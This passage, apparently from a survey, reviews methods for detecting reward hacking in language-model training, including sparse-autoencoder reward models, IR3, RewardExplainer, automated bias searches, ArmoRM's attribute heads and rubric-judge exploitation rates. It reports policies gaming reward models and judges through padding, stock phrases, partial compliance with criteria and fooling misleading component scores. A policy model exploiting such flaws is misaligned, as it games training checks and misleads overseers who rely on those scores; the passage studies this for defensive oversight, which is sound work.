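In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this form, called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, discarded the layers above it, and learned one weight per feature from preference data. Unlike reward models with built-in attribute heads, SARM doesn't need people to rate each attribute separately. The largest version was also slightly more accurate than any other model in the comparison, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

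The scorecard is long, though, with the published settings implying 65,536 features for the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Up to 192 of them are active for any one response. To name the features, Zhang, Shi and colleagues collected texts that activate each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common.

The feature names can mislead. One feature that raises the score is labeled "Ethical considerations". Of its three example texts, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is a stock closing line inviting more questions. If a policy learned to end every answer with that line, an overseer might see the ethics component rise and wrongly conclude that the answers had become more ethical. Zhang, Shi and colleagues showed that multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left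 other scores largely unchanged, but they didn't test whether the features reveal reward hacking.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning. They trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward reasoning from GRPO runs, hoping to find features of good reasoning. The features separated the two groups well, but mostly reflected whether a solution looked complete.

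### Detecting hacked responses with IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, tested whether a feature scorecard can pick out hacked responses. Their method doesn't need access to the reward model, only to the policy before and after training. It relies on a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting policy. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $\pi_E$ the policy after it and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, ideal training gives

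$$\pi_E(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For any prompt, the responses whose probability grew the most during training must be the ones that earned the most reward. IR3 therefore trains a new network to pick out one response by the trained policy from among four by the original policy, and uses the network's score as a reconstruction of the reward. When Beigi and colleagues tried this with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

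A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features. To find the suspicious ones, IR3 needs a set of responses that people already know to be hacked. It calculates each feature's average contribution to the reward on those responses, $\bar H_i$, and compares it with the feature's usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

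IR3 flags a feature if it raises the reward on hacked responses and $H_i$ is above 2. For responses that were too long, it flagged 22 features. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, these fall into needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. To judge a new response, IR3 adds up the contributions of the flagged features.

Beigi and colleagues compared this sum with the total reward and with simple heuristics, such as length, for each type of hacking. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

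| Type of hacking | Total reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The components beat the total by a wide margin in all three cases, but the comparison isn't fair to the total. IR3 chose its features using roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the very type of hacking it then had to detect, while the total reward had no such help. A better baseline would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same labelled examples without any breakdown. If that also scored around 0.9, the credit would belong to the labels. (The abstract also reports precision above 90%, a figure that doesn't appear in the detection results.)

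As Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, IR3 also needs someone to know what the hacking looks like, because it relies on labelled examples to find the features behind it. The method runs only after training has finished. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to detect unreliable preferences in reward models, likewise leaves monitoring during training to future work.

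IR3 offers some evidence on whether editing a component changes the policy as intended, a question Sodhi and colleagues left open. Beigi and colleagues trained policies further with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. These edits changed numerical weights on features of a known fault, so it remains unclear whether deleting a sentence from an ARGO rubric would work as well.

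### Testing an explanation by editing the response

A description can predict a reward model's choices without identifying what drives them. If correct answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, then "rewards correctness" and "rewards length" will both predict the model's choices. An overseer can tell them apart by changing only the length or only the correctness of a response and scoring it again.

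*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train a model that explains why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". A separate language model tests the explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. *RewardExplainer* trained the explainer to favour explanations that passed both tests, then evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models.

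| | Trained explainer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation points to the higher-scoring response | 82–92% | 75–79% |
| Score moves as predicted after both edits | 38–48% | 35–38% |

More than half of the trained explanations failed at least one edit, even though any movement in the right direction counted as a pass. Some failures may be due to the editor, since it's hard to add a behaviour to a text without changing anything else. But in a check on 50 pairs, two language-model judges gave the edits an average of more than 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. ARGO's 76% measures agreement with the reward model's choices, so it is more like the measure in the first row of the table than the one in the second. A criterion in an ARGO rubric could help predict the reward model's choices without being what the reward model responds to.

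An explanation that passes can show that a score reflects something other than correctness. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v=-1$. Both responses are wrong. One gives 4 with no working, and the other works through steps to reach 24. The reward model scored the bare answer 2.4 and the worked one 4.8. According to the explainer, the step-by-step layout made the difference. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6. An overseer who saw only the scores might have assumed that the worked answer was correct.

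He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for shortcuts in one of the reward models. They kept explanations that passed both edits in cases where the reward model disagreed with human preferences. From 50 pairs, they identified six shortcuts, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back and adding precise uncertainty ranges. The explainer had no fixed list of attributes to choose from, but about a fifth of its training examples came from datasets about reward hacking. The prompt that generated its first explanations also mentioned length, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, so it's not surprising that the explainer found several of these.

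### Searching for biases with only the total score

Overseers can test a reward model for a suspected bias without a breakdown, because the same kind of edit works with the total score alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found new biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models. However, somebody has to think of a bias before testing for it.

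Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, handed that job to a language model. For a proposed attribute $A$, they calculate the average change in reward $r$ when a response has the attribute:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A})-r(x,y_{\text{not }A})\big].$$

The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time.

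The search starts with a language model that reads sampled responses and their rewards and suggests attributes more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, so that it won't just list well-known ones. Another model rewrites responses to add each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that best combine higher reward with disapproval from the judge, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process. At the end, three rewriting models from different companies repeat the test on new prompts, and a person removes duplicates and harmless attributes.

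Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of RewardBench 2. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them held up in a final test on unseen prompts. The strangest came from questions about politics:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
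| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search that found the flaw began with a typo in one sampled response. The reward model penalised both of the first two attributes, so testing only the initial suggestions would have missed the flaw. None of the sampled responses checked for triple spaces contained them, so mentioning spacing would not have improved a rubric fitted to those responses, as in ARGO.

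The search also found that on questions about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they tested an attribute of their own, plausible false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers that had them only 16% of the time. An overseer who took the original description literally would have watched for fake quotations and missed other false details.

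The method depends heavily on the judge. One of the ten confirmed biases, in conversations about conspiracy theories, is suggesting a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which many people would consider good advice. If the judge shares a flaw with the reward model, the search will miss it. The first round of suggestions can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the language model was less likely to suggest the right attribute if nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had it. And a real bias may never affect training, because a policy that never writes triple spaces can't learn to exploit them.

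Even so, triple spacing is the clearest case of a flaw that nobody was looking for, and the search found it using only total scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also searched for undesirable sparse-autoencoder features that raise the reward, but describe those first attempts as "not as fruitful". Nobody was looking for broken buttons with ARGO either, but anyone who knew that the reward model had learned from aesthetic comparisons might have guessed that it would neglect function. These methods have mostly examined different reward models, so their results aren't directly comparable. They can also be used together. Once a search has identified triple spacing, an overseer can count it in the policy's responses throughout training and plot it like any other component.

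## Reward models that score several named attributes

A developer can choose the criteria first and train a separate head for each one, instead of extracting criteria from a finished reward model. The best-known open example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* so that people could see why a response scored well. If 60% of a score came from length, for example, a developer could notice this and base the score on helpfulness alone.

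### From 19 scores to one reward

ArmoRM uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to turn a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, $f(x,y)$. Each of its 19 heads is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_i = w_i\cdot f(x,y).$$

Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets. They trained five heads on HelpSteer, where 200 people in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained another five on ratings by GPT-4, and the rest cover safety, general quality and several aspects of code. Two of the 19 heads are called helpfulness because two datasets have different guidelines for rating it.

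A second, smaller network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights, $g_i(x)$, that sum to 1. Apart from a correction for length, the reward is the weighted sum $\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i$.

The gate can change which response scores higher. In a hypothetical example, a reward model has three heads, and a user asks how to unblock a drain. Response A gives thorough instructions for using a strong chemical cleaner but no warnings. Response B suggests a plunger. The user then asks again and mentions a toddler in the house.

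| Head | Response A | Response B | Weight, first question | Weight, toddler mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With the first set of weights, A beats B by 0.80 to 0.67. With the second, B wins by 0.80 to 0.52. (The heads read the prompt too, so in practice their scores would also shift a little.)

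An overseer of a training run therefore needs to log both the head scores and the weights. A small weight can hide a large change in a score, as with the collision term in the CARLA driving reward. If the policy moves from B to A on ordinary questions, for example, the weighted safety score falls only from 0.09 to 0.03. The weights can also change during a run without anyone editing the reward. In a long conversation, the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies, so the policy could in principle influence the weights as well as the scores.

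The correction for length is needed because most of the heads gave higher scores to wordier responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model it was built from. This shows that the total score predicts preferences well, but not that the attribute scores measure what their names say. In an example from the documentation that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with the model, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the model gives its largest weight, 0.199, to the score for code complexity. The next largest weights in magnitude are −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction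 following.

This can happen because Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate to predict which response people prefer, and nothing in that objective favours heads whose names suit the prompt. The code-complexity head learned only from ratings of code, but it outputs a number for any text. If that number helps predict preferences about synonyms, the gate will use it. Researchers who study models that predict through named concepts call this problem leakage, when a concept's score carries useful information that its name doesn't cover. An overseer who saw the code-complexity component rise on a vocabulary question would not know what had improved.

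### An audit of the head names

*Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, an undated post, tests ArmoRM's heads one by one. It is the most direct test of whether the heads measure the attributes they are named after, but it needs careful handling. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, and some of its numbers are inconsistent.

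The post measures how often each head gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. It calls a head valid if this happens in at least 65% of pairs, the average difference in scores is meaningfully positive, and a statistical test gives $p<0.05$. It counts one valid head out of 19 on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between chat responses, and 17 on RewardBench, whose subsets each test a particular ability.

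The third dataset is HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as HelpSteer. The post counts 18 valid heads on 799 pairs that differ in overall quality. It then builds targeted pairs, where one attribute differs by at least two points and the other four by no more than one. For the five matching heads, the preferred or higher-rated response won this often:

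| Head | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The post concludes that the heads work and that hh-rlhf can't show it, because people's choices in that dataset reflect several qualities at once. This is right for verbosity, since a head that picks the wordier response 95% of the time clearly measures wordiness, and there is no reason it should predict which response people like. The conclusion is probably right for complexity too, although that figure comes from only 35 pairs.

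This explanation fits the other three heads much less well. If mixed qualities were the main problem, isolating correctness should have helped the correctness head, but its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.5%. Helpfulness gained less than two points. Targeting therefore helped most with the two attributes easiest to see on the surface of a text, and did little for those an overseer worried about reward hacking would care about most.

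On the 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the post reports that four other heads beat the helpfulness head. The best of them, labelled "engagement", was right 72% of the time, ten pairs more than the helpfulness head. That gap is five percentage points, and the margin of error on each figure is between six and seven. The engagement head was also picked as the best of 18 rivals after the results were known. It is safer to conclude that the helpfulness head showed no advantage in judging helpfulness.

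The count of 18 valid heads can't be right under the post's rule. Four of the five heads in the table fall below the 65% cut-off on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs, and a head labelled "readability" scored 46.9%, so at most 14 heads could have passed. The summary is also wrong that only one head beat chance on hh-rlhf. The "depth" head missed the cut-off there, but it was right on 61.3% of 800 pairs, far more than luck would produce.

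A more serious problem is that the post may have attached the wrong names to some of ArmoRM's outputs. It reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but ArmoRM's documentation lists none of these. The five HelpSteer labels look sound, because the verbosity and complexity heads picked out the right responses so reliably. Results for the other heads, including safety, are much less certain.

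On RewardBench, the head that the post calls safety scored the preferred response higher in 87% of pairs about dangerous requests and 95% of pairs about offensive ones. It also scored the preferred solution higher in 81% of 447 pairs about mathematics, where safety should be irrelevant. If the label is right, the head partly measures general quality, and a policy could raise its "safety" score by getting better at mathematics.

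The poor results on hh-rlhf may also have a simpler cause. The dataset combines pairs where people chose the more helpful response with pairs where they chose the less harmful one, and the post used the first 800 rows. If the harmlessness pairs come first, they could make up most of the sample. The less harmful answer to a dangerous request is often short and unhelpful, so the helpfulness, complexity and verbosity heads would tend to score below 50%, as they did. However, the safety head should then have scored well, and it scored only 52%.

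A better audit would start from the official attribute names and change one attribute of a response at a time. *Reward Auditor* (2025) does something similar for whole reward models. It perturbs the text and measures how the model's confidence in its preferences shifts, so it can find a weakness before any preference flips. Applying this method to each head would show whether adding a factual error lowers the correctness score without changing the coherence score.

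### Heads that move together

The post found that many of ArmoRM's 19 heads rise and fall together, so an overseer watching all 19 curves has fewer than 19 separate chances to notice a problem. Across 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, the rank correlation was 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.863 between the heads labelled safety and honesty. Of the 171 possible pairs, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and the post sorts the heads into roughly five groups.

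The helpfulness and correctness rankings have a correlation of 0.943, so the helpfulness ranking accounts for $0.943^2$, or 89%, of the variation in the correctness ranking. An overseer who already tracks helpfulness therefore learns little from the correctness curve. If a policy learns a trick that raises helpfulness scores, correctness scores will probably rise too, and the overseer may take the second rise as confirmation that the policy has improved, even though the same trick caused both.

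Some correlation is natural, because helpful answers usually are correct. A perfect set of heads would show it as well. But the training method probably adds more. The correlation between heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i)(w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden state varies from one response to another. Even heads with perpendicular weights can move together if the hidden state varies mostly in one direction. For instance, take a hidden state with just two independent numbers, whose variances are 9 and 1. One head adds them and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their weights, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are perpendicular, but the scores have a correlation of $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$.

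The post finds that ArmoRM's head weights are close to perpendicular, and that overlap between them explains only 28% of the variation in correlations. It attributes the rest to the original training of Llama 3. The next stage is a more likely cause, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted the heads to a frozen Llama model that had already been trained to output a single preference score. That training would encourage the hidden state to vary along one direction, from bad responses to good ones. Nobody has tested which stage is responsible, but fitting the same heads to the original Llama 3 would help settle it.

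Correlated heads give overseers a useful warning when their scores diverge. If we treat 0.943 as an ordinary correlation, knowing a response's helpfulness score reduces the standard deviation of its correctness score to about a third of its normal size, since $\sqrt{1-0.943^2}\approx 0.33$. A drop of one standard deviation in correctness, with helpfulness unchanged, would therefore be about three times the typical deviation at that helpfulness score. An overseer tracking the gap between the two curves could spot this drop long before it looked unusual on either curve alone.

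This only works if the correctness head responds to errors, and on the targeted pairs it preferred the more correct response less than two-thirds of the time. Training a policy against the head is likely to make this worse. Each head is a small reward model, so a policy can exploit it like any other. Suppose correct answers in the rating data usually showed their working. The correctness head could learn to reward visible working, and the policy could learn to show working for wrong answers. The curve labelled "correctness" would keep rising, but it would be measuring visible working. The post's tests couldn't detect this, because they used existing datasets rather than responses from a policy trained to maximise the heads' scores.

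### Contributions and causes

A head that supplies most of a high score may not explain that score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how the same kind of inference can fail inside a reward model. Nadaf's library divides the score among the network's internal layers, each of which adds something to the hidden state. It can also replace one layer's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one, rerun the rest of the network and measure how much the score changes.

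Nadaf compared the two measures on ArmoRM and on a single-score reward model called Skywork, using 64 internal parts in each. Parts that contributed more to the score did not tend to have larger effects on it when their output was replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of a part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

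Nadaf's evidence is thin, with one pair of responses per model for each of three qualities. It also concerns layers rather than named heads. The arithmetic for heads is much simpler, because ArmoRM's reward is a weighted sum of head scores, and removing a head from the sum changes the reward by exactly that head's contribution. Nadaf's result matters for working out what in the response raised a head's score, which tracing the score back through the layers doesn't reliably show. *RewardExplainer* uses a more direct method, editing the response and scoring it again.

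Removing a head also may not stop a policy from earning reward for the behaviour that head scored. The post reports a correlation of 0.773 between verbosity and complexity. If a developer removes the verbosity head, a policy could still earn reward for long answers through the complexity head, unless the developer corrects that one too.

### Asking a language model for each attribute

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, such as whether it is factually correct or easy to read. Each attribute gets its own question, so the scores don't come from a shared hidden state. Go and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They then include the response's length as another feature and fit one weight per feature to people's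 choices between responses.

Separate questions don't guarantee separate answers. The features had mostly positive correlations, and the printed examples show why this could mislead an overseer. These are GPT-3.5's scores for three answers to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Readability | Enough detail | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, two sentences | 1.91 | 0.88 | 1.90 | 1.69 |
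| False, three sentences | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| False, one sentence | −0.89 | −1.04 | −0.57 | −0.85 |

The one-sentence answer wrongly attributes the painting to Bernini. It is very easy to read, but GPT-3.5 scored its readability one standard deviation below average. The longer answer, also false, invents a painter and dates the work to the late 18th century, yet it gets an above-average score for factuality. The overall impression of each answer seems to have influenced its scores for specific attributes. A newer model would probably catch these errors, and three examples can't show how often they happen. But a policy that learned to write detailed falsehoods would still score well on this factuality curve.

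The fitted weights are no easier to interpret. Readability has a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 scores the features and −0.120 when Flan-T5, a smaller model, scores them. Weights often change sign like this when features overlap, because the fit can divide credit between them in many ways. Some feature names also run opposite to their scales. The "biased" scale runs from 1 for very biased to 10 for not biased at all, so a rising "biased" curve means the outputs are being scored as less biased.

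However, the method held up well when used as a reward. Go and colleagues tested it with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ selects more strongly for a high score. They treated a separate reward model as the gold standard, trained each type of preference model on its judgments, and checked whether the preference model's score and the gold-standard score kept rising together as $n$ grew.

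| Preference model | Rank correlation with gold, chat data | Rank correlation with gold, Reddit data | Largest $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 16 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 256 |
| Standard single score | 0.665 | 0.057 | 256 |

The Flan-T5 row is the fairest comparison, because the standard model was built from the same language model and tested under the same optimization pressure. The GPT-3.5 version was tested under less pressure. A common measure of how far best-of-$n$ moves from the original policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is 1.8 for 16 responses and 4.5 for 256.

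It's less clear that splitting the score into parts caused the improvement. Another language model, Claude 2, preferred responses chosen with Flan-T5's features to ordinary ones 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the standard model. But a version that scored only helpfulness reached 70.7%, and the difference from 74.2% is about the size of the statistical error. Most of the benefit seems to come from using an existing language model to judge responses instead of training one on 20,000 comparisons. Go and colleagues didn't repeat the gold-standard test with a single question, so splitting the score may have helped more there.

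Go and colleagues plotted each feature's average score against the amount of optimisation. The scores for detail and for considering the context rose more than the score for readability, and the context score climbed faster towards the end. They suggest that this graph makes it easier to understand what the optimisation favours, but they didn't test whether anyone could use it to tell when the reward and the gold score began to diverge. The experiment therefore supports the claim that scoring named features reduces reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether this helps overseers detect it.

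### A limit for each component

Components can also act as separate alarms. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards that combine several simpler reward models. Each one is a useful guide up to some score, after which pushing it higher makes responses worse. Their method tries to bring each component to its threshold $\theta_i$ and hold it there, while keeping the policy $\pi$ close to the original policy $\pi_0$. In general form, the training problem is

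$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu}\ \Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-\theta_i\big)\Big].$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved. Each $\mu_i$ is a weight that grows while its component is below the threshold and shrinks once the component rises above it.

The component scores here contain information that the total lacks. If two components each have a threshold of 5, scores of 5 and 5 are fine, but scores of 8 and 2 mean that the policy has pushed the first component too far, even though both pairs add up to 10. An overseer who knows the thresholds could stop the second run at once, which fits what Wang and colleagues call an early-stopping indicator in their survey.

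The thresholds are hard to find. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), applies the method to a single learned reward model. It trains policies with no penalty for straying from the reference policy, plots their reward against scores from a gold model, and looks for the point where the gold scores start to fall. It repeats this several times and keeps the most cautious value. The threshold therefore records over-optimization that was already detected using the gold model.

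A developer can't find each threshold separately and reuse it in any combination, because Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the components significantly affects where the thresholds lie. If two components overlap as much as ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness, raising one also raises the other, and a threshold measured for one alone may be wrong for the pair. Their constraints improved the quality of the trained policy. This is again evidence of less hacking, but they didn't compare overseers who saw the components with overseers who saw only the total.

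### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses two reward heads to deal with one known problem, the tendency of reward models to favor longer responses. Both heads read the same hidden state, and their sum predicts people's preferences. Training pushes the first head to correlate with response length and the second to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other.

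ODIN uses decomposition to prevent reward hacking. It scores length in a separate head so that the developer can remove it, and an overseer who wants to monitor length can count words instead. The remaining score is a single number, so it doesn't show what else the policy might exploit.

A correlation removed in the training data can also return when the policy's responses change. In ArmoRM's correction for verbosity, for example, the right $\lambda_i$ under ordinary correlation is the slope of the line that predicts head $i$ from verbosity on the reference data. If that slope is 0.5 but the policy later writes responses for which it is 0.8, the corrected head still gains 0.3 points for every extra point of verbosity. An overseer who assumes the head is independent of length might then rule out padding.

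The closest recent successor is Fein and colleagues' mechanistic reward shaping. They look for a direction in the reward model's hidden state that tracks a known bias, then remove its influence on the score. The method needs little labelled data. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order without making the reward model noticeably less accurate, and it also worked on kinds of data they hadn't used to find the directions.

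But Fein and colleagues found that this treatment worked less well on sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles. They attribute the difference to complexity, because the easier biases behave like simple directions that a linear tool can isolate. ArmoRM's heads are also linear, so a head for sycophancy might be unreliable even with good training ratings. Without such a head, sycophancy is harder to measure than length.

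## Rubric judges and the mistakes policies learn to exploit

A rubric's scores are only as reliable as the language model that assigns them. If that model gives undeserved credit to some way of writing, training will reinforce that way of writing along with the good ones.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty judges and answer checkers. They conclude that a judge's error rate matters less than whether the policy can trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no behaviour reliably triggers them. Errors that depend on something in the response are more dangerous. In one surveyed run, stock opening phrases could sway the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", which anyone reading a few of them would have noticed. Rubric judges mostly err by being too generous and tend to cause subtler problems, such as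 ordinary-looking answers that get credit for things they don't quite do.

### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from mistakes like these. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain they trained once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The reference judge was a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

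Before training, they compared the candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers:

| Training judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

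The last two columns are shares of all criteria, which makes the weak judge's credit look more reliable than it is. The panel gave the untrained policy only about 25% of the available medical reward. If the weak judge missed 7 points of that and wrongly added 10, it credited about 28% in total. By this rough calculation, over a third of its credit was wrong before training.

### The exploitation rate

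As training raises the score, the policy earns some of the new credit honestly and some of it through the judge's mistakes. The *exploitation rate* is the dishonest share. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the panel marked the answers. A criterion $k$ is newly credited ($N_k=1$) if the training judge passes it now but didn't at the previous check. The credit counts as wrong ($J_k=1$) only if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight,

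$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and every panel member rejects the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 2. The exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. If even one panel member had accepted the criterion worth 3, the rate would be 2/12, or 17%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

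The rate describes only recent gains, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total reward is undeserved. The rate can also rise without the policy learning a new exploit, because once real improvements run out, much of the new credit may come from borderline criteria that fail at one check and pass at the next. Still, by the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel rejected most of what the judge was newly rewarding, which is a good reason to stop training.

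The weak training judge's own scores gave no such reason, because in all four runs they were highest at or very near the final check. An overseer who broke those scores down by criterion would have seen the same mistaken marks.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations, and asked it to write a sentence on why the judge had failed. They sorted these sentences into three main types. The last column of the table below gives invented examples, based on the earlier question about a patient who missed a dose of blood thinner.

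| Type of failure | Share | A diagnosis from the study | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three items, each explained; the judge accepted several relevant examples | The answer must say when to take the missed dose and warn against doubling up, but it gives only the timing |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The judge found the recommendation but didn't check for the required explanation | The answer must explain why ibuprofen is risky, but it only says to avoid it |
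| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The judge matched the general topic without verifying the specific claim | The answer must say that black stools can be a sign of bleeding, but it only says that bleeding is a side effect |

The most common specific mistake, about a third of all cases, was passing a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. The judges did this even though their instructions said to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as many times as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes, and that mix barely changed during training.

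This stability makes the mistakes easier to anticipate. Someone reading a rubric before training could split each two-part criterion into two separate criteria, leaving the judge less to overlook, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. But an overseer couldn't have used the mix of mistake types to tell when hacking began, because training produced more of the same mistakes and the mix hardly changed.

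The diagnoses also assume that the panel was right. GPT-5.4, which wrote them, is a member of the panel, and it was instructed to explain why the training judge had been fooled without being asked whether it had been.

### How far to trust the panel

To check whether the panel was suited to its role, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain. They scored each judge out of 100 with macro-F1, which averages its accuracy on passes and on fails. The panel's unanimous rejections scored just over 80 in both domains. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

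But the strong training judge scored 80 on agreement with experts, the same as the panel members. When two judges match experts equally well, either could be wrong when they disagree, so some of the credits counted as the strong judge's errors may have been correct. The experts also labelled ordinary answers from GPT-4 models, not answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

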